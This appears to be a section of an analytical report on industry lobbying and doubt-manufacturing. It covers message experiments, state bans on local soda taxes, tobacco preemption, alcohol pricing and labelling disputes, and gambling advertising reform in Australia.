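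Citizens in this model never wonder who wrote the reports, but *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) covers a situation in which trust is part of the problem. According to the Erb Institute's account of the work, *Sowing doubt and undermining science* (2020), policymakers often rely on science-based campaign groups for information, but they can't be sure how credible a group is. A company can respond by creating a think tank to oppose the group. In the model, the think tank acts as a group that might be radical rather than as a credible moderate, presumably because a credible moderate would have to admit the harm when the evidence was strong. Even so, the think tank can't always get the company the best result that persuasion could achieve in theory.

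### Testing industry messages on people

The models assume that people update their beliefs by a fixed rule. In *Manufacturing doubt* (2022), which shares its title with the economists' paper, Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues tested how people respond to real messages. They ran five randomized trials with members of an online survey panel, covering smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, alcohol in pregnancy, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels and climate change. Each person read one short text without being told its source. In each trial, about half read a statement from an industry or an organization it sponsored, and the rest read one from a health body, scientific source or campaign group. Participants then said whether they were certain that the product increased the risk, uncertain, or certain that it didn't.

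The industry texts mostly pointed to other causes. In a 1992 text, British American Tobacco listed diet, viruses, heredity and stress among the factors associated with cancer, and said that only further research would fill the gaps in knowledge about lung cancer. In the matching text, the National Health Service called smoking the biggest single risk factor for the disease.

In Maani and colleagues' study, 3,284 people read an industry text and 3,297 read an independent one. The odds of being uncertain, or wrongly certain that there was no risk, were 1.6 times as high among those who read the industry texts, though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.28 to 1.99. The ratio was 2.24 among people who said they knew little about the subject and 1.28 among those who said they knew a lot. Because these are ratios of odds, a ratio of 1.6 means that the share of people misled rose by less than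 60%. If 15% would have been unsure or wrong after reading the independent text, about 22% would be after reading the industry's. *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), a critique of the study on the blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, estimated a similar increase of seven percentage points.

The blog mainly objects that many of the industry texts were true. Drinkaware, a British charity funded by the alcohol industry, listed age, family history and other risk factors for breast cancer alongside alcohol. The matching text, from a campaign group, read "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." This is correct but easy to misread, because Group 1, which also includes processed meat, describes how strong the evidence is, not how great the danger is. An Australian industry-funded text on pregnancy even advised women not to drink at all.

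The objection works for some of the texts but not all. An industry-sponsored Canadian group stated that nobody had shown moderate drinking to cause breast cancer. Coca-Cola argued that sugary drinks could not be a simple cause of obesity because young Finns drank little soda and were often overweight, while the Dutch drank more and were less often overweight. A comparison of two countries is almost no evidence of what soda does to a person. Even a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out, which is how the propagandist in the model succeeds.

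A more serious problem is that the trials had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the industry texts created doubt or the independent ones removed it. Some of the independent texts also nearly stated the answer to the question that followed. The trials therefore don't show how much doubt the industry adds to what people already think, but they do show that people are less sure after reading the industry's version than after reading the independent one, which is useful for a government deciding who should write public health advice.

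The trials also measured beliefs in the same sitting. Maani and colleagues then gave everyone accurate information, as they should have, so they could not check later whether the doubt had lasted. Hiding the source also makes the results harder to apply, because readers might trust a text less if they saw a cigarette company's name on it and more if they saw a charity's.

### Warning people in advance

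A later experiment tested labels and warnings. According to Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*, 1,045 American adults answered questions about an ExxonMobil advertisement made to look like a news article. Some saw a label saying it was a paid advertisement, and others first read a message warning them about misleading claims. The University of Cambridge quotes Michelle Amazeen, who led the work, as saying that the label helped people recognize that it was an advertisement, but not that it was biased and misleading. The warning made people less susceptible but did not protect them completely. This is a reason to doubt that disclosing a sponsor is enough, whether in an advertisement or a journal.

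An Australian experiment on warnings measured support for policies, which is closer to a vote than a belief about risk is. Scully, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Competing with big business*, had 6,000 adults listen to mock radio segments about a tax on sugary drinks or alcohol, or a ban on sports sponsorship by those industries. Some heard only a short statement of the health problem. Others heard a health advocate argue for the policy, and some of those also heard a warning about the industry's motives and likely arguments, a mother's story about her daughter, or both. About two weeks later, 3,285 returned and heard an industry spokesperson argue against the policy for roughly two and a half minutes.

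Among those who returned, average support fell from 4.87 to 3.79 on a seven-point scale, from leaning in favour to leaning slightly against, and it fell by about a point in every group. People who had heard the advocate give only the ordinary arguments ended up 0.26 points above those who had heard just the statement of the problem. With the warning added, the difference was 0.31 points, and with the mother's story it was 0.32. Scully and colleagues emphasize that warnings and stories strengthened people's resistance, but neither did detectably better than the ordinary arguments.

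Everyone who returned heard the spokesperson, so the experiment can't separate the spokesperson's effect from the effect of two weeks passing. Nearly half of the original participants also dropped out. In a real campaign people hear both sides many times, whereas these participants heard the industry's side last, just before the question. The fall is still large enough to matter if even part of it carried over to a ballot, since Santa Cruz passed its soda tax with only a little over 52% of the vote.

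In the segment, the spokesperson described obesity and alcohol harm as complex problems, and argued that government should not intrude, that people are responsible for their own choices and that the industry could regulate itself. None of this required claiming that the products were safe, so a listener could accept everything scientists say about sugar and still find the arguments persuasive.

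## State laws that forbid local rules, from tobacco to soda taxes

Campaigns to persuade voters are expensive, and an industry has to run a new one in every city that proposes a tax. A state law against local taxes makes those campaigns unnecessary. Tobacco companies began seeking such laws in the 1980s, and soft drink companies won their first ban on local soda taxes in 2017.

### Why one capital is easier than many councils

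The soda industry can block local taxes across a state by winning one fight in the state capital, for a law that forbids them. Without such a law, it has to fight city by city. If 30 cities each considered a soda tax and the industry had a 90% chance of winning each fight, it should still expect to lose three, and its chance of winning all 30 would be only about 4%.

Beverage companies spent $30 million fighting local soda taxes in California in 2016, according to Crosbie, Schillinger and Schmidt (2019) in *State Preemption to Prevent Local Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages*. San Francisco, Oakland and Albany passed their taxes anyway. Two years later the American Beverage Association, the industry's main trade body, spent $7 million on signatures for a statewide initiative and won a ban on new soda taxes in every city. The comparison leaves out what the industry spent on lobbying, but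 the industry still got far more for its money the second time.

Local taxes also produce evidence. When one city taxes soda and a similar city nearby does not, researchers can compare them. If sales fall by 15% in the taxed city and by 5% in the other, the tax probably accounts for about ten percentage points of the drop. Each new city that adopts a tax allows another comparison, with different shoppers and a different tax rate. A state ban on local taxes prevents new comparisons, so researchers can study only the cities that taxed soda before the ban. Those cities tend to be unusual. Berkeley's residents, for example, drank far less soda than other Americans. The industry can then truthfully say that nobody knows how a tax would work in a more typical place.

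More evidence would not necessarily have led to more taxes. Garibay and colleagues found that research on California's local taxes was not enough to persuade the legislature to pass a statewide tax.

Public-health lawyers call a law that stops cities from going further than the state "ceiling preemption", as opposed to floor preemption. A state can use such a law to replace local rules with its own, as California did in 2008 when it passed a uniform law on nutritional information in restaurants. But *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws* notes that states frequently forbid stricter local rules without setting any of their own. Several states, for example, forbid cities to regulate the toys that restaurants give away with children's meals, and *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* notes that they offer no state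 rule instead.

### Smoke-free laws

In the 1980s and 1990s, the tobacco industry faced local bans on smoking in restaurants and workplaces. It allied with restaurant and hotel associations and argued that one state standard would be better than a patchwork of local ones. Many of the resulting state laws looked like anti-smoking measures because they restricted smoking in a few places, but they also forbade towns to do more. At the end of 2001, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, so the state standards that towns could not exceed were weak.

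Health groups disagreed about whether to accept these laws. The American Heart Association and the American Lung Association at first accepted them as a compromise, hoping to repeal the ban on local rules later. By the time health groups agreed to oppose such bans, 17 states had passed them. Lawyers and health advocates formed a national task force in 1995, and 12 more states that were considering such bans never enacted them.

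Repeal was slow. Crosbie, Schillinger and Schmidt found that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 laws preempting local smoking bans, after an average of 11 years. (A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 12.) The typical law lasts longer than this average suggests, because the average excludes the other 15 laws, which were still at least partly in force.

States have also kept adding preemption in other areas of tobacco control. Since 2015, 40 states have raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that seven of them also introduced or widened a ban on local age rules when they did so, and none removed one. Such bills give health advocates the same choice they had in the 1980s, between a useful statewide rule now and the freedom of cities to go further later.

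### Four tactics

Eric Crosbie and Laura Schmidt drew on the tobacco fights to develop a framework of four industry tactics. An industry works through front groups and trade associations, which give it a unified message. It lobbies policymakers in key positions, such as members of the committee that will hear the bill. It tries any open legal route, whether a bill, a ballot initiative or a rider on an unrelated law. It also sues cities or threatens to sue them.

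Crosbie, Pomeranz and colleagues (2021), in *State Preemption*, applied the framework to soda taxes and found all four. In New Mexico, someone added a ban on soda taxes at the last minute to a 300-page bill on other tax matters, and many legislators did not know it was there. In Pennsylvania, a coalition that included the American Beverage Association sued Philadelphia, arguing that state law already preempted its tax. The state's supreme court upheld the tax in 2018, four to two.

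The match with tobacco is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because nearly any business that wants a law passed will use its trade association, talk to the relevant committee and consider going to court. Crosbie and colleagues also use the term "front group" broadly, applying it even to a joint council of the Teamsters, a real union with its own members to consider. Some of the others were campaign committees that disclosed their funders, but usually in small type below a long list of supporters, so few voters would have noticed from a flier who was paying.

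### Eight attempts in two years

Between 2014 and 2017, seven cities and the Navajo Nation passed soda taxes. Four of the cities were in California, and the others were Philadelphia, Boulder and Seattle. The cities charged between one and two cents an ounce. The industry's opponents also had money. KVCR's *How Did Berkeley Pass A Soda Tax?* (2014) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave more than $650,000 to the Berkeley campaign, which won 75% of the vote.

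Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, also passed a soda tax but repealed it after four months. One of the commissioners who sponsored the repeal had received $123,000 from the American Beverage Association, according to Crosbie and colleagues. The industry could evidently still win some local fights, but from 2017 it also sought state laws forbidding local soda taxes.

| State | Route | Proposed | Result |
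|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Bill | February 2017 | Withdrawn, November 2017 |
| Illinois | Bills | August 2017 | Withdrawn, January 2019 |
| Michigan | Bills | 20 September 2017 | In force, 26 October 2017 |
| Arizona | Bill | 30 January 2018 | In force, 16 March 2018 |
| Pennsylvania | Bill | April 2018 | Withdrawn, October 2018 |
| Oregon | Ballot measure | June 2018 | Voters rejected it, November 2018 |
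| California | Bill | 24 June 2018 | In force, 28 June 2018 |
| Washington | Ballot measure | July 2018 | Voters approved it, November 2018 |

No city in Michigan or Arizona had a soda tax when the state legislatures banned local soda taxes. Both laws passed so quickly that health groups had no time to organize against them.

Washington and Oregon voted on the same day, and campaigners in both states presented their measures as protection for groceries. A "yes" vote for affordable groceries was a vote to ban soda taxes, which could easily confuse voters who liked the tax. Washington approved its measure by 55% to 45%, while Oregon rejected its measure by 57% to 43%, according to Avalara's *Local soda taxes now prohibited in Washington*. In Washington, the industry spent $22.4 million and its opponents spent $126,000, a ratio of 178 to 1. In Oregon, the donations to supporters listed by Crosbie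 and colleagues total about $6.5 million, while opponents received a single donation of $2.1 million.

The two results may mean that opponents can win if they have enough money to be heard, but the measures also differed. Oregon's would have amended the state constitution and barred both the state and its cities from taxing food and drink, whereas Washington's left the state free to impose its own tax. Some Oregonians may have voted against their measure because it was broader.

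Crosbie and colleagues estimate that the industry spent $50 million or more on the eight attempts, but their list of donations supports a lower figure. About $17 million of the listed money went to an Arizona campaign called "Yes on 126", including $8 million from a fund run by realtors. Arizona banned soda taxes through a bill, HB 2484, not a ballot measure. Without that campaign, the donations total about $33 million, most of it spent in Washington.

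### California's bargain

The California deal worked because the industry threatened to pass an initiative that was much worse than a ban on soda taxes. It would have required a two-thirds vote for new local taxes, including those for libraries and fire services. The beverage association paid to collect signatures from April to June 2018. About a week before the deadline for putting initiatives on the November ballot, its lobbyists offered to drop the initiative in return for the ban.

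A legislator who liked soda taxes could still have good reason to accept the industry's offer. If she thought the two-thirds rule would do 20 times as much damage as the ban, accepting was the better choice as long as the initiative had more than a one in 20 chance of passing. The industry didn't need to show that it would win in November, and it never had to pay for the campaign. The offer also divided the industry's opponents. Public-sector pay depends on local taxes, so unions that might have sided with the health groups had more to lose from the initiative than from the ban.

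The bill became law five days after it appeared. Crosbie and colleagues list nine members of the legislature's health committee who voted for it and had received money from drinks companies, grocers or unions, usually a few thousand dollars each. They also list $54,400 that the beverage association gave to Governor Jerry Brown. But they don't list what the members who voted against the bill received, so we can't tell whether its supporters received more than its opponents. The threat alone could explain the result, since it applied equally to legislators who had taken no money from the industry.

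The two-thirds rule would have been a serious obstacle to soda taxes too, although not everywhere. Berkeley's 75% would have cleared it.

### The ban in court and at the ballot box

The 2023 appeal ruling left the ban itself in place. Cal Cities' *Appellate court finds state law unconstitutionally penalizes charter cities* (2023) explains that the law was invalid only to the extent that it punished cities with their own charters. A charter city could now pass a tax without risking its sales-tax revenue, but it would still have to persuade a court that the ban did not apply to it.

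Santa Cruz took that risk in November 2024, when voters approved a soda tax of two cents an ounce. It won 52.4% of 30,144 votes, a margin of about 1,450. Lookout, a local news site, reports that the beverage association spent almost $2 million against the tax, or more than $60 for every vote cast. The industry warned in mailers that the tax would lead to expensive litigation, and the association and its allies sued the following May.

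The case depends on whether soda taxes are a matter of statewide concern, because only then can a state law override a city's charter. The business groups argued that the taxes are a statewide concern because high grocery prices affect all Californians, according to BeverageDaily's *California’s soda tax war reaches crucial battle in Santa Cruz* (2025). The judge who sided with the city in June 2026 disagreed, Santa Cruz Local reports. The city will keep collecting the tax until any appeal is over. If the ruling stands, the 2018 ban will apply mainly to cities without a charter.

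Berkeley's voters approved Measure AA, which doubles the city's sugary drink tax to two cents, without waiting for an appeal. The measure had 76.3% of the vote in early returns, according to Berkeley vs Big Soda's *Berkeley Voters Approve Measure AA, Expanding Nation's First Sugary Drink Tax* (2026). KALW's *Berkeley Ballot Measure AA* (2026) reports that the American Heart Association gave the campaign more than $304,000 and that no group had publicly opposed the measure as of mid-October. In 2014 the industry had covered the walls and floor of a Berkeley train station with advertisements. This time it may have decided that it could not win in the city, or that a court was a better place to fight. San Francisco's soda tax advisory committee has also discussed doubling that city's tax.

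Californians also finally voted on a two-thirds rule, Proposition 43, which would have required two-thirds approval for local taxes that citizens propose for particular purposes. Like the 2018 ban, it came out of a bargain. Anti-tax groups gave up a more sweeping initiative for a milder one that left existing taxes alone, according to Commercial Observer's *California Voters Will Decide If Local Taxes Should Be Harder to Approve* (2026). Its main named backers were taxpayer associations, not drinks companies. Voters rejected it, CBS News reports.

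That result suggests that the legislators of 2018 might have won if they had refused the industry's demand, but they couldn't have known this. The 2018 initiative covered more taxes, and it would have gone to voters in a different election year, with the beverage industry campaigning for it.

Limits on local taxes can be popular elsewhere, and an industry doesn't always have to force them on cities. In the same month, 62% of Arizona's voters approved Proposition 316, which freezes local grocery taxes until mid-2027, then caps new ones at 2% and requires a local vote on them. The executive director of the state's league of cities and towns signed a letter supporting it (Inklebarger, 2026, *Grocery taxes, soda taxes and school meals*).

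### What the surviving taxes did

Oakland has a longer series of sales data than Berkeley, where sales of taxed drinks were 9.6% below prediction in the first year. *Evaluation of the sugar-sweetened beverage tax in Oakland, United States, 2015–2019* used retail sales data and found a "sustained, net reduction" in the volume of sugary drinks people bought after the tax. The survey in which consumption rose by 4% in Oakland and San Francisco doesn't contradict this, because it took place before either city's tax began. Sales data don't depend on people remembering how much soda they drank, but they don't show who drank it.

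The Oakland researchers also estimated that the tax would improve people's quality of life and save society money. Those benefits depend on smaller purchases leading to less disease, which takes far longer to observe than a change in sales.

Supporters of the taxes also cite figures selectively. The Berkeley campaign's announcement cited reductions in consumption of "more than 50% in some communities" over three years. This may be true of those communities, but it is five times the drop in the store data, and the announcement did not mention the smaller figure.

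### The industry's case

The industry's main public argument is that soda taxes hurt poor families. One campaign video showed a single mother in Chicago who said she couldn't afford the tax. At one cent an ounce, a pack of twelve 12-ounce cans costs $1.44 more if the store passes on the whole tax. A household that buys one pack a week would pay about $75 a year. That is 0.25% of a $30,000 income and 0.05% of a $150,000 income, so the tax does take a larger share of the poorer household's income.

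Supporters reply that poorer families also suffer more of the disease and would gain more from drinking less. But only families who cut back get that benefit, and the rest still pay the tax. Crosbie, Schillinger and Schmidt cite a 2015 estimate that a national tax of a penny an ounce would save $23.6 billion in health care over ten years and raise $12.5 billion a year. Consumers and companies would therefore pay about five times as much in tax as the health system saved. Whether poor households come out ahead depends largely on how the government spends the revenue. Berkeley's new measure gives 42.5% to school nutrition and gardening programmes and another 42.5% to community nutrition education, health services and drinking water. A family may value these services but can't use them to pay for groceries.

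A second objection is that shoppers will drive to the next town. The tax they save on several packs could pay for the petrol, and every sale that moves across the city line costs a local shop money without improving anyone's health. Some of the 6.9% rise at the comparison stores outside Berkeley may have come from Berkeley shoppers. Mexico's tax is national, so it is much harder to avoid by going to another town. Sales there fell by 7.6% within two years, close to Berkeley's figure, but the two places differ in too many ways to settle how much of Berkeley's drop was sales moving elsewhere.

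If cross-border shopping is the problem, a statewide tax would address it better than a ban on local taxes, but the beverage industry also opposed a statewide tax in California.

Companies have a fair point that uniform rules are easier to follow. A distributor who supplies Oakland, Boulder and Seattle has to keep track of three rates and three definitions of a sugary drink. Technology companies now make a similar complaint about state AI laws, as do prediction markets about state gambling laws. But the state bans on local soda taxes didn't make the rules uniform, because California's left four cities' taxes in place and Washington's left Seattle's. A single state rule can also be confusing. Avalara, which sells tax software, reports that months after Vermont's tax began, shops there were still struggling to tell which drinks it covered.

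### What the bans prevented

Legislative records show when a bill appeared, what it contained, who voted for it and who gave money. In California, the ballot initiative, the bill and the initiative's withdrawal all came within days of each other, which is enough to establish that the industry obtained the ban on local soda taxes by threatening something worse. The records can't show how many cities would have taxed soda without the ban.

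Crosbie and colleagues found that Santa Cruz, Davis and Marin County withdrew soda tax proposals after the California ban. In Oregon, supporters of a tax in Multnomah County, which includes Portland, lost momentum as soon as the industry proposed its ballot measure, even though the measure later failed. Avalara counted only four other places in California where a soda tax was a real prospect in 2018, so the immediate loss was probably only a handful of taxes.

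Crosbie and colleagues point out that no local government passed a soda tax between 2017 and the time they wrote, and they attribute this to preemption. But only four states had passed bans, so the bans alone don't explain why cities in other states stopped too. Many of those cities may have lacked the legal power to tax drinks, and others may have feared that a tax would provoke a ban. The cities most willing to tax soda may also have already done so, or Cook County's quick repeal may have discouraged others.

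The three successful bills that went through legislatures took an average of 29 days, while the three that failed there took about 11 months. However, Crosbie and colleagues set out to exclude failed attempts that lasted less than six months, because they could not find all the short ones. A bill that a committee chair killed in a week would not be counted. Excluding such bills makes failure look slower than it was and the industry's record of four wins in eight look better than it was.

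The best way to see what a ban prevented is to look at what happens when it ends. After Colorado repealed its ban on local tobacco rules in 2019, cities there launched 40 campaigns for new regulations, including nine tax proposals that passed by solid majorities. Local demand may already have been growing, which would help to explain why the legislature lifted the ban, so the ban may not have been holding back all 40 campaigns. California could provide the same test for soda taxes. Santa Cruz passed the first new one in November 2024, some 20 months after the appeal ruling, and other cities had reason to let it pay the legal bills before they tried their own. If the appeal courts side with Santa Cruz, the number of charter cities that follow before the ban expires at the end of 2030 will give a much better idea of what the industry gained from the $7 million it spent.

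## Case studies of alcohol and gambling lobbying

Alcohol and gambling companies have delayed health measures in court, warned governments about trade, paid for research and let sports leagues argue for them.

Case studies of these disputes can show how one step led to the next, but not how often lobbying works. Suppose industries fight 100 health measures and defeat ten. If researchers write about all ten wins but only two of the 90 losses, readers will see industries winning ten of 12 fights, or 83%, when they won 10%. Researchers therefore have to look deliberately for cases that industry lost. The Scotch whisky industry suffered one clear defeat.

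### Scotland's minimum price

In May 2012 the Scottish Parliament passed a law letting ministers set a minimum price for each unit of alcohol (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). They chose 50p. The policy targeted the cheap, strong drinks that heavy drinkers buy. A three-litre bottle of strong cider contains 22.5 units, so a shop that had sold it for around £4 would have to charge at least £11.25. The minimum price for a pint of ordinary beer would be £1.14, far less than any pub charged.

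The Scotch Whisky Association and two European trade bodies sued, arguing that the minimum price restricted trade within the European Union and that higher taxes could achieve the same result with less interference. The argument for taxes was reasonable, since a minimum price lets shops keep the extra money while a tax gives it to the public. Ministers replied that a tax would also raise the price of drinks that did less harm, and that supermarkets could absorb it. The case went to the EU's highest court and back before the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Scotland in November 2017. The minimum price took effect in May 2018, six years after the vote.

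In its 2023 evaluation, Public Health Scotland estimated that the policy had cut deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year, and alcohol sales by 3%. The estimated fall in hospital admissions was small enough to be due to chance, and some dependent drinkers reported spending less on food. Alcohol deaths in Scotland rose during the pandemic. The estimate of lives saved comes from a comparison with England and could be wrong if the pandemic changed drinking differently in the two countries.

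Ministers had hoped to introduce the minimum price in April 2013. If it would have prevented 156 deaths a year from then on, the five-year delay led to nearly 800 deaths. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows whether the effect would have been the same in earlier years. The delay shows how an industry can gain from a lawsuit even if it loses, since companies went on selling cheap alcohol while the judges deliberated.

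The drinks trade was divided over the minimum price. The owner of Tennent's, Scotland's best-known lager, supported it, as did much of the pub trade, which had been losing customers to cheap supermarket alcohol. Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists predicts this kind of split. The whisky producers' defeat has lasted, and Scotland raised the price to 65p in September 2024.

### Warning labels in Yukon and Ireland

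In November 2017 researchers began putting bright warning labels on bottles and cans in the government liquor store in Whitehorse, the capital of Yukon in northern Canada. One label warned that alcohol can cause cancer. Trade associations for beer, wine and spirits objected, and the territory's government stopped the labelling after about a month. The World Cancer Research Fund, a charity, attributes the decision to the threat of legal action. The minister responsible said the territory did not want to pay for a long court case.

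Yukon had only about 40,000 people, so a million-dollar legal bill would have cost each of them $25, compared with less than 20 cents per person in Scotland. No judge heard the industry's legal objections, so nobody found out whether they were sound.

The study resumed a few months later with labels about standard drinks and low-risk drinking, but without the cancer warning. Results from the first weeks suggested that the warning had made more people aware of the link between alcohol and cancer, but a month was too short to learn whether it would also make them drink less.

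Ireland went further and made cancer warnings law. Rules signed in 2023 would have required health labels on all alcohol sold there from 22 May 2026, but in July 2025 the government postponed them to 2028. The Irish Times' *Delay on health labelling on alcohol comes amid uncertain trading environment* (2025) reports that insiders attributed the delay to "fierce lobbying", but also that ministers were nervous about trade and did not want to add to businesses' costs. *Trade bodies welcome Ireland alcohol health warning labels delay* (Holland, 2025) reports that two senior officials gave fear of American tariffs as the reason.

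Lobbying and trade concerns are overlapping explanations for Ireland's decision to delay alcohol warning labels until 2028. The Drinks Business reports that Drinks Ireland, which represents brewers and distillers, met the prime minister in early 2025, asked for a delay and stressed that the Trump administration opposed the cancer warnings. The lobbyists may have raised a new concern or repeated one the government already had. Dated notes from before the meeting could help show which. The government's own trade forum also warned that the labels could harm Irish products abroad, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government delays introduction of alcohol warning labels until 2028*. Exports would not have carried the labels, so this harm depended on foreign governments retaliating or foreign drinkers hearing about the labels.

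Producers now have longer to prepare, but they may never have to use the labels. On the day the rules were due to start, the campaigner Sheila Gilheany wrote that industry bodies were openly saying the pause would become more than a delay (*New alcohol labels should have been introduced today, but lobbyists derailed them*). There is a precedent in Thailand, where a plan for graphic alcohol warnings met strong opposition at the World Trade Organization in 2010–12. According to the World Cancer Research Fund, Thailand never introduced them.

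### The trial of one drink a day

The American trial of moderate drinking was meant to settle whether a daily drink protects the heart, but it stopped soon after it began. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, planned to assign 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none and follow them for about six years. Five large alcohol companies pledged roughly $68 million of the $100 million cost through a foundation that raises private money for the agency.

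In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that scientists and NIH officials had sought funding for the trial from alcohol companies years earlier. NIH rules forbade staff to solicit such gifts. NIH investigators found that some staff had hidden these contacts from colleagues, and that the early discussions with industry seemed to have biased the trial's plans towards a favourable result. The NIH director ended the trial that June, when about 100 people had enrolled.

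The investigators' scientific objection was that the trial could have found a benefit to the heart while missing harms such as cancer. For example, if half the participants were women, 2% of the women who abstained developed breast cancer over six years, and a daily drink raised that risk by 10%, the researchers would expect roughly 39 cases among 1,950 abstainers and 43 among 1,950 drinkers. Chance alone would typically make two such groups differ by about nine cases, so the trial could not have reliably detected a real difference of four. It had a much better chance of detecting an effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths, which are more common at the ages it covered.

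Even if the scientists had reported every result honestly, the companies could have advertised a benefit, with no equally strong evidence of harm to set against it. Stopping the trial prevented that but left the question about the heart unanswered.

### The American drinking guidelines

Without a large trial, officials had to rely on observational studies when they revised the US dietary guidelines, which had advised men to have no more than two drinks a day and women no more than one. Two groups of experts reviewed the evidence and reached different conclusions. In December 2024, a National Academies committee requested by Congress found that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower death rate than people who never drank, but women who drank moderately had a 10% higher risk of breast cancer. In January 2025, a second group, working for the health department, published a draft report that found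 that the risk of dying from alcohol rose even at low levels of drinking.

Alcohol trade groups called the second review an unauthorized duplicate of the first and accused its authors of bias against alcohol. More than 100 members of Congress had already asked the department to stop the review. In September 2025, some of its authors said officials had told them that the department would not send the final version to Congress.

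The new guidelines, published in January 2026, set no daily limit and advised Americans to drink less for better health. The industry had avoided a stricter limit, such as one drink a day for men as well as women. But it had also lost the government's assurance that two drinks a day were within the limit for a man, which some producers may have valued. The new advice is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to apply. A man who has three drinks every night could tell from the old advice that he was over the limit, but now he has to decide for himself how much less is enough.

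The sequence of events is consistent with successful lobbying, but the administration had its own reasons to want short guidelines, and scientists genuinely disagreed. Drafts showing who removed the limits, and when, would be better evidence than the final text.

### Responsible gambling

The gambling industry uses the phrase "responsible gambling" to make a similar appeal to individual judgement. In this view, gambling is harmless for most people and dangerous for a few who can't control themselves, so the remedies are warnings, helplines, spending limits that customers set for themselves, and treatment for those who still get into trouble. This makes the speed of slot machines and the number of advertisements people see look like minor details.

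These remedies can help. By April 2026, more than 60,000 Australians had signed up to a national register that bars them from licensed betting sites. But the idea also gives people who lose control a reason to blame themselves. *'Playing to extinction'*, a paper on gambling and suicide, describes how advertising gambling as fun isolates people in difficulty and makes them likely to think they are seriously at fault. They may then be too ashamed to ask for help.

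For years Britain let gambling companies decide how much to pay to address gambling harm. A 2005 law allowed ministers to impose a levy, but they relied instead on donations. Companies had to donate, but some gave as little as £1. Most of the donations went to a charity now called GambleAware, which commissioned much of the country's research on gambling harm and paid for most of the specialist treatment.

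Even without orders from its donors, a charity funded by gambling companies has a reason to commission a study of counselling rather than one of dangerous products if it expects them to welcome the first and resent the second. GambleAware supported a compulsory levy and called for stricter rules on advertising, so it was not simply a mouthpiece for the industry. But the NHS stopped taking the charity's money for gambling clinics in England in 2022, partly because patients were uncomfortable with where the money came from.

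The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers, so an online company that wins £100 million pays about £1.1 million whatever the research finds. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. According to *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a review of gambling marketing rules, advertising still depends partly on a voluntary industry code, which critics fault for relying on outdated evidence and not being transparent enough.

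### How the industry frames the problem

For the Australian study *Power and Other Commercial Determinants of Health*, researchers interviewed 20 politicians, advisers, regulators, lobbyists, industry representatives, journalists and academics in early 2021 about how the food, alcohol and gambling industries' ideas reach governments. The interviewees most often described the industries' softer influence as the power to shape how people talk about a problem.

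One interviewee, who had worked as a political staffer, a lobbyist and an industry representative, thought people expected too much from government. This person's answer to someone with a problem was "you have two arms and two legs, you fix it yourself". About half the interviewees mentioned that alcohol and gambling can be addictive, but they rarely asked how addiction affects a person's ability to choose. A minister who already sees gambling harm as a matter of self-control needs little persuading from a lobbyist.

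The interviews are better evidence of what these people think than of who taught them those views. Australians valued personal choice long before betting companies hired lobbyists. Interviewees from industry played down its influence, while researchers and journalists emphasized it. The study's researchers invited 31 industry representatives, but only six took part, and one gambling body complained to the researchers' university about bias.

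The researchers argue that companies would not spend much on lobbying and donations if these had no effect. Ansolabehere and colleagues used similar reasoning about American donations but reached the opposite conclusion, because companies gave so little. Applying either argument to Australia requires knowing how much companies spend on influence there, which is hard to find out because disclosure rules are weak.

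Gambling companies vary their arguments. During Finland's recent gambling reform, they seldom claimed that regulation was unnecessary and more often suggested alternatives to the proposed rules, according to *Corporate Political Strategies and Discursive Frames of the Gambling Industry*. This makes sense if a company expects a law to pass and wants to influence its content.

### Australia's advertising ban

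In June 2023 an Australian parliamentary committee chaired by Peta Murphy, a member of the governing Labor party, unanimously recommended ending all advertising for online gambling within three years. Polls showed that about three-quarters of Australians wanted a ban.

Some of the strongest opposition came from Australian sports leagues, which receive a share of the money bet on their games. Reuters' *Exclusive-Australian politicians took $147,000 of match tickets while weighing sports betting ban* (2025) cites a person who saw a confidential submission from the National Rugby League (NRL). The league received about A$70 million a year from its share and expected a ban to cut that by more than half. It also attributed a third of its A$400 million in annual broadcasting income to betting advertisements.

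People familiar with the campaign told Reuters that a lobby group for the leagues coordinated it. The leagues invited politicians to matches and seated them near officials whom the organizers had briefed on what to say about the ban. Between June 2023 and March 2025, politicians accepted 312 free tickets worth about A$245,000, including A$29,000 worth for Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. That is nearly A$12,000 a month, compared with about A$6,500 a month in the 2019–2022 parliament. But the pandemic closed stadiums for part of the earlier period, and politicians attended football before anyone proposed a ban, so the tickets alone don't show that hospitality increased because of the proposal. The interviews with people who planned the campaign are much better evidence.

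On 22 October 2024 Albanese and his communications minister met the NRL and then the Australian Football League (AFL), according to Capital Brief's *NRL and AFL met Albanese, Rowland shortly before Labor shelved gambling curbs* (2025). On 25 November ministers confirmed that they would not act on the gambling curbs that year. This timing doesn't prove that the leagues changed the government's decision. The AFL had also emailed Albanese an alternative set of rules, and comparing those rules with the government's later proposals would be a better test of its influence.

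The government announced its own package in April 2026. In its formal reply to the committee that May, it said only that it "notes" all 31 recommendations (Australian Government, 2026). SBS reports that the government published the reply on the day of the national budget, when most political reporters were busy, and adopted none of the recommendations in full. Parliament passed the resulting law on 19 August, and most of the advertising limits start on 1 January 2027. The table compares the committee's plan, as Monash Lens' *Gambling reform* (2023) describes it, with the law set out in the Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed*.

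| Advertising | Committee's plan | Law passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online and social media | Banned in the first phase | Allowed for logged-in adults who have not opted out |
| Radio at school drop-off and pick-up | Drop-off ban in the first phase | Banned at both times |
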